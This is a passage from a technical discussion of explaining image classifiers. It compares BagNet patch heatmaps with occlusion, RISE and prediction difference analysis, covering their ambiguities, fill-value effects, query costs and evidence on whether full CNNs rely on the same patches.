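A BagNet's heatmap assigns evidence to whole patches, so it doesn't guarantee which pixels within a patch produced that evidence. Since BagNet-33's patches start only 8 pixels apart, one small detail can brighten many cells. Suppose a car badge 5 pixels wide adds 6 to the "car" logit of every patch that contains all of it. Three or four patches along each axis will contain it, so the badge can produce a 4 by 4 block of bright cells. Those patches cover 57 by 57 pixels, and a reader might think the evidence came from a much larger object.

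The overlap can also help narrow down the source, because all 16 patches in the block share a square of 9 by 9 pixels. If a single detail is responsible, it probably lies there. But 16 patches that each contain something different, such as parts of a long chrome strip and its reflections, could produce an identical heatmap.

To turn patch logits into a pixel map, one can divide each logit equally among the pixels of its patch and add up the shares where patches overlap. A logit of 6 then gives each of the patch's 1,089 pixels about 0.0055. Giving the badge's 25 pixels 0.24 each and the rest nothing would also add up to 6, so the equal division is a drawing convention that does not follow from the network's computation.

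BagNet-9 has much less of this problem because its patches overlap by only one pixel, but it is also less accurate. *PatchGuard* reports undefended accuracies on ImageNette of 92.5% for BagNet-9, 95.9% for BagNet-17 and 97.2% for BagNet-33.

The heatmap also does not identify which feature inside a patch supplied the evidence. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how the network combines evidence from patches into a decision. Within a patch, a BagNet is an ordinary deep network, and the effects of separate changes need not add up. Suppose a patch with a "car" logit of 6 shows part of a tyre and the shadow under it. Covering either one might reduce the logit to 5, while covering both might reduce it to 0. No split of the 6 between tyre and shadow would match all these results. In the tench example, Brendel and Bethge had to look at the patches themselves to find the fingers.

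Context independence makes such follow-up tests easy to run. If the input is a single crop of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet-33's grid shrinks to one cell, whose logits are the same ones the patch would get in any image. One can paint out the tyre or recolour the shadow in the crop and run the network again without considering the rest of the scene.

### The ambiguity of a single map

As noted in Section 1, adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding $m_i$ to every class's logit at a single patch $i$ also leaves them unchanged, because all the image's logits rise by $m_i/N$ and softmax cancels the shared increase. Here is the earlier four-patch example with 7 added to both of the sky's logits.

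| Patch | "Car" | "No car" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Window of a building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sky | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1 |

The probability of "car" is still 0.73, but the sky is now the brightest patch in the "car" map. The differences have not changed, and by that measure the sky is still evidence against "car".

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove this for a form of class activation map that adds up to the logit, as a BagNet's heatmap does up to a constant factor. One can add any grid of numbers to the maps of all classes without changing the prediction. The differences between maps do not have this freedom, and together they determine the probability, because

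$$P_c = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} e^{-(S_c - S_{c'})}}$$

and each $S_c - S_{c'}$ is the average of the difference between two patch maps.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show how such a shift can arise from a network's weights. Adding the same positive constant to one feature's weight for every class brightens all the maps wherever that feature is strong, without changing any probability. Subtracting a large enough constant can turn positive evidence negative. Two BagNets could therefore give the same probabilities for every image and still have quite different heatmaps. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) show the same problem outside image classification in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, where they plot six small models with three classes and one input feature. All the classes' curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third, yet all six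 models make the same predictions.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes from this ambiguity that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". That seems too strong for a BagNet trained in the usual way. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not push a classifier to relate the shared part of its logits to image features. For the same reason, the shared part tends to stay small. For an image whose true class is $y$, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to logit $c$ is $P_c$, minus 1 if $c = y$. These gradients add up to zero over the classes, so under the stochastic gradient descent that Brendel and Bethge used, the loss changes the differences between the classes' weight vectors but not their average. If training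 starts from small random weights, the average over 1,000 classes starts near zero and stays there.

In such a network, the 1,000 logits of any patch average to roughly zero, so a single class's map shows approximately how that class compares with the average class, which is often not the comparison a reader wants. A patch of fur with a logit of 8 for "Siberian husky" and 9 for "malamute" looks bright in the husky map because most of the other 998 classes have nothing to do with fur. Subtracting the malamute map from the husky map shows that the patch favours the malamute.

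### Cancellation and magnitude

Even in a difference map, the total can hide large pieces of evidence that almost cancel. Suppose the four patches of one image have differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1, while those of another have 21, −19, 1 and 1. Both average 1 and give the same probability, although the second image has strong evidence in both directions. Percentages make little sense for the second image, since its first patch alone supplies 525% of the total. The usual training loss does not discourage such cancellation, though an added penalty can push most of the map towards zero. Cancellation can also happen inside a patch, where a feature that favours "car" and one that opposes it may produce a logit near zero, so that part of the heatmap looks empty.

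Some evidence suggests that negative patch logits matter little for accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues set them all to zero in *PatchGuard*, BagNet-17's accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%. Accuracy is an average over many images, so strongly negative logits may still decide the prediction for some of them.

The sizes of the positive logits are harder to interpret. BagNet-33 lost little accuracy when Brendel and Bethge thresholded its patch logits to ones and zeros, and they conclude that the amplitude of the heatmaps is not decisive. Metzen and Yatsura's network, which uses only binary patch scores, supports this. It reached 86% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about the same as the 85.4% that *PatchGuard* reports for an ordinary BagNet, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

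Another result in *PatchGuard* seems to contradict this. With negative logits set to zero, capping BagNet-17's patch logits at 15 reduced its ImageNette accuracy to 92.3%, and capping them at 5 reduced it to 87.9%. ResNet-50 still reached 99.0% with a cap of 5. Xiang and colleagues explain that only a few of a BagNet's patches provide evidence for the right class, so the logits from those patches must be large to outweigh the rest.

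The two results are compatible if what matters is whether a patch's logit passes some fairly high level. A well-chosen threshold separates strong patches from weak ones and discards only the differences within each group. A cap of 5 makes a logit of 30 count the same as a logit of 5, so many mildly misleading patches can outweigh a few good ones. If so, an auditor should take the contrast between bright and dim regions seriously, but not small differences among the bright ones. In BagNet-33, a patch with a logit of 12 contributes exactly twice as much as one with a logit of 6, but the difference changes the image logit by only about 0.01.

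The brightest region of a heatmap may not be necessary for the network's answer. Xiang and colleagues removed an 8 by 8 block of cells from BagNet-17's 26 by 26 map, trying every position. Average accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.7%. The network misclassified 4.1% of images when nothing was removed and 8.5% for at least one position of the block. It therefore classified 91.5% of images correctly whichever block was removed, including the block with the strongest evidence.

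## How does occluding the full network compare in cost and in what it shows?

An occlusion heatmap, unlike a BagNet's, describes the full network. Making one takes hundreds or thousands of passes through that network, and the result depends partly on what replaces the covered pixels.

### Covering one region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply lowered this probability, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, hiding the wheel affected the answer most, even though the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering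 on the car. Strong activity inside a network therefore doesn't reliably show what its answer depends on.

To make such a map from logits, the auditor follows four steps:

1. Choose the size of the square, how far it moves each time, and the fill value, which replaces the covered pixels.
2. Submit the original image $x$ and record its logit $S_c(x)$ for class $c$.
3. Cover region $i$, submit the altered image $x_{\setminus i}$ and record $S_c(x_{\setminus i})$.
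4. Write the difference between the two logits at the location of region $i$, then move the square and repeat from step 3.

The value for region $i$ is

$$O_c(i) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus i}).$$

A region's occlusion score is positive if covering the region lowers the class score, and negative if covering it raises the class score. A 33×33-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time has 24 positions in each direction on a 224×224-pixel image, and these 576 regions coincide with the patches of BagNet-33.

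Many services return probabilities instead of logits, and when the network is confident, even a large change in the logits can barely change the probability. Suppose there are two classes and the logit for "car" leads by 10. Covering a region that reduces the lead by 3 lowers the probability of "car" by less than 0.001. If "car" leads by only 2, the same reduction lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.27. The auditor can avoid this problem by using $\ln(P_c/P_{c'}) = S_c - S_{c'}$ to recover the difference between any two logits, provided the service reports enough decimal places. If the service returns only a label, the auditor can still map the positions at which covering the image changes the label, as Zeiler and Fergus also did.

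Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, use a logarithmic scale too. Their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates what the classifier would answer if region $i$ were unknown. Instead of painting the region grey, it fills the region with several samples of plausible pixels and averages the resulting probabilities to get $P_c(x_{\setminus i})$. The value of the region is its weight of evidence,

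$$\text{WE}_c(i) = \log_2 \frac{P_c(x)}{1 - P_c(x)} - \log_2 \frac{P_c(x_{\setminus i})}{1 - P_c(x_{\setminus i})}.$$

With two classes and a single sample, this is the change in the logit difference divided by $\ln 2$, so the region worth 3 in the example above would get about 4.3 in both images.

A simple statistical model of image patches generates the samples, filling each window of 10 by 10 pixels with new contents that fit the surrounding border of a 14 by 14 patch. The window moves one pixel at a time, and each pixel's final value in the map is the average over all the windows that contained it. Zintgraf and colleagues found that larger windows blurred the map, while very small ones made it hard to tell which areas counted for the class and which against it.

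Because the weight of evidence depends on probabilities, it measures one class against all the others. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face counted for "cockatoo" while parts of its body counted against it, most likely because they were evidence for "white wolf", the network's second-ranked class. Zintgraf and colleagues also compared maps made before and after the softmax. For an elephant, the logit maps of the three highest-scoring elephant classes looked much alike. The maps made after the softmax differed, and showed that the ears determined which of the three classes scored highest. Difference maps are preferable in a BagNet for the same reason.

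Zintgraf and colleagues also compared three full networks, which bears more directly on proxies. For one photograph of a balloon, AlexNet's map gave weight to the sky, while the map for VGG, a deeper network, gave far more weight to the basket than to anything else. They suggest that the basket helped VGG rule out "parachute". Networks trained for the same task, including a proxy, can evidently depend on different parts of the same image.

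### Covering many regions at once

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover a random half of the image, on average, in every query. Their method starts with a 7 by 7 grid and keeps or removes each cell with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells, shifts it by a random number of pixels, and multiplies the image by the result, which dims the removed areas to zero. If $M_k(u)$ is the value of mask $k$ at pixel $u$, $f$ is the network's score for the class and $p$ is the average mask value, the importance of the pixel over $K$ masks is

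$$R(u) = \frac{1}{pK} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(u),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, points out that apart from the smoothing this is simply the mean score over the masks that keep the pixel. A pixel that makes no difference therefore gets the average score over all masks, not zero, and only the contrast between pixels is informative.

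Petsiuk and colleagues used one map made this way to explain an error. Their ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" was brightest on a black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some maps were still noisy because the masks were sampled randomly.

### What speed and locality are worth

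Rosenzweig and colleagues prefer a BagNet to occluding a ResNet directly because it is faster and, more importantly, local. A 24 by 24 occlusion heatmap takes 577 passes through the full network, one for the original image and 576 for the altered ones, while a BagNet heatmap takes one pass. Brendel and Bethge measured 570 images per second for ResNet-50 and 155 for a BagNet. At those speeds, the occlusion heatmap takes about 1.0 second and the BagNet heatmap about 6.5 milliseconds, so the BagNet heatmap is roughly 157 times faster to produce.

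This comparison assumes that both networks run on the same hardware, that the auditor uses one fill value, and that the occlusion heatmap has as many cells as the BagNet's. Finer or more elaborate maps take longer. RISE's 8,000 masks would take 14 seconds at the same speed. Prediction difference analysis needs about 462,000 passes for a 224-pixel image, because the window has 215 positions in each direction and each position needs 10 samples. Zintgraf and colleagues report that it took 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG on their hardware. The speeds used here were also measured on batches of 64 images. Occlusion always has enough altered copies to fill a batch, but an auditor who wants a single BagNet heatmap has only one image to run and will wait longer than 6.5 milliseconds.

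Training the proxy offsets this saving. Each heatmap saves about one second, so around 3,600 heatmaps make up for one hour of training on a single graphics processor. Rosenzweig and colleagues don't report how long their BagNet took to train, but we can estimate it roughly. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. Training for 90 rounds through the data would then take the equivalent of 270 BagNet passes per training image, while each heatmap saves the equivalent of about 156. The auditor would need about 1.7 heatmaps per training image to make up for the training, or more than two million for ImageNet.

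The estimate is worse for the BagNet on the driving data that Rosenzweig and colleagues used. They trained for 150 rounds, and their heatmap has only 198 cells, so occlusion would need 199 passes per image. If the relative speed of the two networks is the same at their image size, the BagNet saves computing only after about 8.5 heatmaps per training image. They discarded some of the data set's 41,277 images and trained on about 80% of the rest, so reaching that point could take up to 280,000 heatmaps. Their test set can't have had many more than 8,000 images, so occluding the ResNet-50's input across the whole test set would probably have taken far less computing than training the BagNet did.

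Speed is therefore a good reason to use an already trained BagNet, but a doubtful reason to train a new one. The number of queries may matter more to the auditor. One occlusion heatmap takes 577 queries, or about a minute if the supplier's service answers ten a second. Heatmaps for 1,000 images take 577,000 queries, which the supplier may charge for or refuse. Making heatmaps with a BagNet takes no queries, though testing the highlighted regions on the full network does.

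A region's occlusion value depends on the rest of the image as well as on the region itself. Suppose a car classifier needs only one visible wheel to give a high score. Covering the only visible wheel lowers the score a great deal, but covering an identical wheel in a photograph that shows two may change nothing. Ranking all the regions in a data set by occlusion value would therefore mix the effect of each region with the effect of its surroundings. A BagNet's patch logits depend only on the patch, so an auditor can use them to rank patches across the whole data set, although the ranking then applies to the BagNet.

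Even for a BagNet, occlusion and the built-in heatmap measure different things. Covering a region changes every patch that overlaps it, so

$$O_c(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j \in B(i)} \big( \ell_c(x_j) - \ell_c(\tilde{x}_j) \big),$$

where $B(i)$ is the set of patches that overlap region $i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ is patch $j$ after the covering. For a 33-pixel square and BagNet-33, this set contains up to 81 patches. Each of them gets a new logit that depends on the fill value and on the edges the square creates. The result is a blurred version of the heatmap mixed with the BagNet's response to the square itself, so the two kinds of map would differ somewhat even if the BagNet matched the full network perfectly.

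### Making occlusion cheaper

The occluded copies of an image share most of their pixels, so running each one from scratch repeats most of the work. Krypton, a tool presented in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019), avoids much of this repetition. It stores the output of every layer for the original image and, for each position of the occluding square, recomputes only the values that the square can affect, which gives exactly the same heatmap as running every copy in full.

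The speedup depends on how quickly the receptive field grows from layer to layer. VGG-16, where it grows slowly, ran up to 5.4 times faster on a CPU and 3.9 times faster on a GPU. For the smaller ResNet-18, the gains were 2.1 and 1.6 times. Inception3, which has many parallel branches, ran slower on the GPU.

Krypton can save more time by approximating. One option stops the affected area from growing beyond a chosen share of the grid, which ignores the weak influence at its edges. Another first makes a coarse map with widely spaced squares, then returns to the most sensitive areas with closely spaced ones. If the coarse spacing is $s_1$, the fine spacing $s_2$ and the share of the image examined closely $r$, the second option reduces the number of queries by a factor of

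$$\frac{s_1^2}{s_2^2 + r s_1^2}.$$

With spacings of 24 and 8 pixels and a quarter of the image examined closely, the number of positions falls from 576 to 208, a factor of about 2.8. All the techniques together made VGG-16 up to 34.5 times faster on a CPU and 16 times faster on a GPU. The best GPU result for ResNet-18 was a 6.2-fold speedup. With a similar gain for ResNet-50, an occlusion heatmap would still take about 25 times as much compute as one BagNet pass.

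The auditor can use only the coarse-to-fine search, which works with queries alone, because reusing stored layer outputs requires access to the network's internal values. However, the coarse pass can miss a region smaller than the square, and the fine pass then does not test that region.

*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) goes further and replaces the repeated passes with an estimate. It computes the gradient of the score once and multiplies it by the change in the pixels:

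$$S_c(x_{\setminus i}) \approx S_c(x) + \nabla S_c(x) \cdot (x_{\setminus i} - x).$$

A gradient can estimate the effect of covering every position with one forward and one backward pass, but computing it requires access to the weights. The estimate is only reliable for small changes to pixel values. Covering even a small region can change its pixels a lot, as when light grey replaces a black tyre.

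One could also train a separate network to predict the full network's occlusion heatmaps in a single pass. Unlike a BagNet trained on the labels, this network would learn from the full network's responses, but training it would first require making enough occlusion heatmaps. Its predicted heatmap for a new image could also differ from the one occlusion would produce.

### Two regions, two kinds of dependence

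Suppose the full network's score for "car" depends on two distant regions, A and B, such as the front and rear wheels. One version of the network gives a score of 10 only if both regions are visible, like the two-wheel unit described earlier, while another gives 10 if either is visible.

| Visible regions | Score if both are needed | Score if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 10 |
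| B only | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

If an image shows two wheels and the network needs both, each wheel's region gets an occlusion value of 10. If either wheel is enough, covering one changes nothing, so both regions get 0. The heatmap is then blank on the wheels even though the network depends on them completely, and an auditor might conclude that the network doesn't use them.

A BagNet has to approximate both patterns with a sum, because the wheels are too far apart to fit into one patch. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when A and B are visible and 0 otherwise. If all four cases are equally common, the sums with the smallest squared error are

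$$\text{both needed: } 5a + 5b - 2.5, \qquad \text{either suffices: } 5a + 5b + 2.5.$$

Each wheel has a value of 5 in both patterns, and only the constant differs. A constant in the BagNet's bias shifts every heatmap cell by the same amount, so the contrast between the wheels and the rest of the image is the same in both patterns. Such a proxy therefore cannot show the auditor which pattern the full network follows.

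Comparing the two networks' answers would not reveal the problem either, because the proxy would agree with the full network every time and still misrepresent how the wheels combine. If a score above 5 means "car", the first sum gives 7.5 when both wheels are visible and at most 2.5 otherwise, which is right in all four cases. The second gives 2.5 when neither wheel is visible and at least 7.5 otherwise, which is also always right.

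RISE behaves more like the BagNet here than like the sliding square. Its masks produce the same four cases about equally often if the wheels lie in different parts of the mask. When the network needs both wheels, the average score is 5 over masks that keep wheel A and 2.5 for a region with no effect. When either wheel suffices, the averages are 10 and 7.5. Wheel A scores 2.5 above a region with no effect in both patterns, so the two maps look the same once the colours are scaled to each map's range. RISE avoids the blank map because many of its masks hide the other wheel.

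When either region A or region B is enough for the classification, a method that searches for a single best mask has two equally good solutions, keeping only A or keeping only B. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) trains a small network to produce masks of any requested area. For some images, different starting weights led to plausible masks that did not overlap. This could be because either region was enough, or because the search failed.

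Real training images are harder for the BagNet because the four cases are not equally common. Most side-view photographs of cars show both wheels. If the data contained only images with both wheels or neither, the sums $10a$, $10b$ and $5a + 5b$ would fit equally well, and the BagNet could put all the weight on the front wheel by accident. The auditor can at least edit an image to create the missing cases for the full network.

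Covering both wheels in the same query distinguishes the two patterns. This lowers the score by 10 in either pattern, whereas the separate effects add up to 20 when both wheels are needed and to 0 when one is enough. Doing this for every pair of 576 regions would take 165,600 more queries, or nearly five minutes per image at ResNet-50's speed. Combining only a few regions, chosen for example from a BagNet's heatmap, would take far fewer queries.

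### Fill values and unnatural images

To measure what a region contributes, the fill should remove the region's information without adding any of its own. In a classifier that adds up weighted pixels, if pixel $j$ has brightness $x_j$ between 0 and 1 and weight $w_j$, replacing its brightness with $v$ gives an occlusion value of $w_j(x_j - v)$. A mid-grey pixel with a weight of 2 therefore gets a value of 1 with a black fill and −1 with a white one. A black pixel gets 0 with a black fill whatever its weight, so covering a black tyre with a black square could make the tyre look irrelevant.

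In a deep network, the fill can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of an image on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but they found that a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail, so it may still recognize a blurred wheel.

The deletion metric, a common test of heatmaps, replaces an image's pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to more than 15 explanation methods for the same ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and different fills, including plain values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another, so a researcher could choose a fill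 that favoured a particular method.

In linear models, which explanation methods score best provably depends on how pixels are occluded. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9, and another has a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.1. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.3, so the first seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second seems more important. Occlusion and RISE are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero, but methods based on gradients alone do best when the fill adds noise.

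The experiment shows that the fill affects how researchers grade heatmaps. It doesn't measure how much an occlusion heatmap would change with another fill. But making an occlusion heatmap involves the same replacement of pixels, so the same concern applies, and Picard and colleagues mention that several black-box methods also depend on a fill. The auditor has to check how large the effect is for a given network and image.

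A better fill is hard to find because a fill should remove information without making the image unusual, and these two requirements conflict. Picard and colleagues measured how well each fill suppressed the network's logits and how far it moved the image from the training data. They measured that distance to the nearest training image, using the network's own features. The existing fills that removed more information also produced more unusual images. The network often confidently predicted a class even when the whole image was fill.

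Realistic fills bring back the first problem. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will fill the covered background with more snow, and the score will hardly change. Covering the dog might even add snow. Prediction difference analysis has a milder form of this weakness, because a region gets a high value only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. When Zintgraf and colleagues introduced sampling from neighbouring pixels, the maps concentrated more closely on the objects. But if a network relied on a large area of plain car paint, the map could be dim there because the samples would look the same.

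Picard and colleagues propose generating a separate fill image for each network to bring the inputs of its last layer close to zero. This fill achieved a better compromise than the usual ones, but the auditor can't use it because generating it requires access to the network's internal values.

A drop in the score is also ambiguous because it may come from the missing information or from the strangeness of the altered image, as Hooker and colleagues argue in work summarised by Picard and colleagues. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias. According to Picard and colleagues, the work by Jain and colleagues suggests that the problem is somewhat better defined for vision transformers. A user with access to a transformer's internals can leave out tokens instead of painting over parts of the image, but the auditor can only submit complete images.

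An auditor can guard against this by repeating the map with several fills and distrusting regions that are bright under only one of them. Five fills would take 2,881 queries per image, or about 5 seconds at ResNet-50's speed. A BagNet's heatmap avoids the problem because nothing in the image is covered, but the problem returns if the auditor then edits images to test whether the highlighted regions also matter to the full network.

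### The methods side by side

The costs below are for one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| | BagNet-33 heatmap | Sliding square | Prediction difference analysis | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 BagNet pass, plus training | 577 queries | About 462,000 queries | 8,000 queries for ResNet-50 |
| Access needed | Training data and task | Output scores | Output probabilities, plus images for modelling the fill | Output scores |
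| Resolution | 33-pixel patches, 8 pixels apart | 33-pixel squares, 8 pixels apart | 10-pixel windows, 1 pixel apart | Soft-edged cells of about 32 pixels, shifted at random |
| Interactions between distant regions | Impossible in the BagNet, so absent from the map | Affect the values, but need joint covering to identify | Affect the values, but need joint covering to identify | Averaged over random combinations |
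| Effect of the fill | None | Strong | Reduced by sampling, but predictable regions look unimportant | Strong |
| Network the map is true of | The BagNet | The full network, on altered images | The full network, on altered images | The full network, on altered images |

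## Do full networks rely on the same image patches as BagNets?

A BagNet's heatmap can guide the auditor only if the full network responds to at least some of the same patches. Brendel and Bethge tested this in 2019 by comparing their BagNets with VGG-16 and three deeper convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-152, and DenseNet-169). All of them had been trained to classify ImageNet images. The BagNets were more similar to VGG-16 than to the deeper networks.

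### Similar outputs

The simplest comparison uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. VGG-16's logits had a correlation of 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with BagNet-17 and 0.88 with BagNet-33. Squared, these values mean that BagNet-9's logits account for 49% of the variation in VGG-16's, and BagNet-33's for about 77%.

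Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since both networks learned the same labels and any accurate classifier gives the right class a high logit. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint, because it does not show how either network reached its decision. The two-wheel example in Section 4 showed why matching outputs are not enough to establish that.

They also plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy in each ImageNet class against that of the full networks, and VGG-11's against VGG-16's for reference. The networks had fairly similar patterns of errors. This is weak evidence too, because some classes, such as two dog breeds that look alike, are hard for any classifier. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so two networks with 80% accuracy in a class each get ten images wrong, and they could have none of those images in common.

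### Distant parts and scrambled images

In a BagNet, the effects of changes to distant regions add up exactly, as Section 3 showed. Brendel and Bethge measured how close full networks come to this. They divided each image into squares and covered every second square in every second row with its average colour. If the squares are 28 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has 64 of them, and 16 are covered, with 28-pixel gaps between them. One query with all 16 squares covered gives their joint effect on the logit. Another 16 queries, each with one square covered, give the individual effects, which are then summed. The test result is the correlation, across many images, between the joint effect and this sum. It is 1 for a BagNet whose patches are no wider than the gaps.

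VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. The interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks.

However, a high correlation does not prove that the effects add up, because correlation does not depend on scale. In the earlier network that needs both wheels, the joint effect is always half the sum of the separate effects. If the size of the effect varies from image to image, the correlation is 1 even though the wheels interact strongly. The test would reveal the interaction if either wheel were enough, because the separate effects would be zero and could not be used to predict the joint effect.

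A BagNet's answer also does not depend on where its patches are in the image. Testing this in a full network is harder, since cutting up an image and shuffling the pieces creates new edges and splits features that cross the cuts. Brendel and Bethge instead used an algorithm for texture synthesis, which generates a new image with the same hidden-layer statistics as the original. If $a_j(u)$ is the value of grid $j$ at cell $u$, the algorithm matches

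$$G_{jk} = \sum_u a_j(u)\, a_k(u)$$

for every pair of grids in a layer. Because the sum runs over all cells, $G_{jk}$ records how strongly two features occur together but not where they occur.

VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these scrambled images, though people found many of them hard to recognise. The network evidently needed little information about the images' overall arrangement. The test favours VGG-16 somewhat, since the algorithm preserves the kind of hidden-layer statistics that such a network uses to compute its answer. It also leaves out ResNets and DenseNets, about which there is more doubt, because this kind of texture synthesis did not work for them, for reasons that researchers did not fully understand.

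### Covering the patches a BagNet ranks highest

The most direct test is to cover the patches that matter to the BagNet and check whether the full network loses confidence. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, ranked the squares by a heatmap, and covered the 100 highest-ranked ones, about 13% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. They then measured the full network's probability for its leading class. The lower this probability, the better the heatmap identified regions the network depended on.

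Brendel and Bethge compared the BagNets' heatmaps with those of four methods that use the full network's internal values. Saliency maps show the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients average this gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the units of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. DeepLIFT is similar, but uses the difference between each unit's value for the real image and its value for a reference image.

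| Heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

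The BagNets' heatmaps beat all four methods on every network, except that DeepLIFT did better than BagNet-33 on VGG-16. This is striking because the BagNets' heatmaps use no information about the network being tested.

The BagNets may have done well partly because the methods they were compared with are weak. BagNet-17's lead over DeepLIFT is tiny on VGG-16 (0.151 against 0.162) but large on ResNet-50 (0.263 against 0.379), because DeepLIFT does much worse on ResNet-50. Yet the other tests suggest that VGG-16 is more similar to a BagNet than ResNet-50 is. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) mentions later checks in which most gradient-based methods mainly detected edges, whatever the model predicted.

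The table doesn't include occlusion or RISE maps, so the auditor can't use it to judge whether a BagNet is a better guide than querying the full network directly. Occlusion would probably do well on this test, because it measures nearly the same thing. The probabilities also depend on the fill value, as in other deletion tests.

Another limitation is that the test identifies which regions matter but not which features the network uses within them. Suppose a full network recognises a dog by the outline of its head and a BagNet recognises it by the eyes. Covering the eyes also damages the head, so both networks lose confidence. Any map that marks the main object would do fairly well for the same reason. Brendel and Bethge included random masking as a baseline, but it does not rule out the possibility that the BagNet maps do well just by marking the object. Masking random parts of the object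 would be a stricter baseline.

BagNet-17 had the best heatmap for all four networks, even though BagNet-33 is more accurate and its logits agree more closely with VGG-16's. One likely reason is that wider patches spread a small detail over more of the heatmap, so fewer of the 100 covered squares fall on the detail itself. Choosing the proxy whose outputs best match the full network's might therefore give an auditor a less useful heatmap.

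The deeper networks were harder to disrupt. Covering the patches that BagNet-17's map ranked highest lowered the probability to 0.151 on VGG-16 but only to 0.371 on ResNet-152, which still had much of its evidence. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account. The deeper networks may also start out more confident, or have more local evidence elsewhere in the image.

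### Texture and local shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which Brendel and Bethge co-wrote, also supports using BagNets as a proxy. The team generated 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time and VGG-16 82.8%, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. A small patch can show texture but not the shape of a whole cat, so a network that classifies by texture should resemble a BagNet.

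Geirhos and colleagues also showed that this preference depends on the training data. They repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made local texture a poor guide to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of its answers, up from 22%. BagNets could not adapt in the same way. On ordinary ImageNet, BagNet-33 had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When trained and tested on the repainted images, BagNet-33 reached 48.9% and ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, while BagNet-9 reached only 10.0%.

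The gap in accuracy can therefore help an auditor judge whether a BagNet could be a good proxy for a given task. If the full network is far more accurate, it must be using something the BagNet can't. A small gap is less informative, since networks can reach similar accuracy in very different ways.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the earlier interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the "texture" in the mixed images often contained pieces of shape, such as contours, and filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Even if a network prefers texture when the two cues conflict, it may not need texture when they agree.

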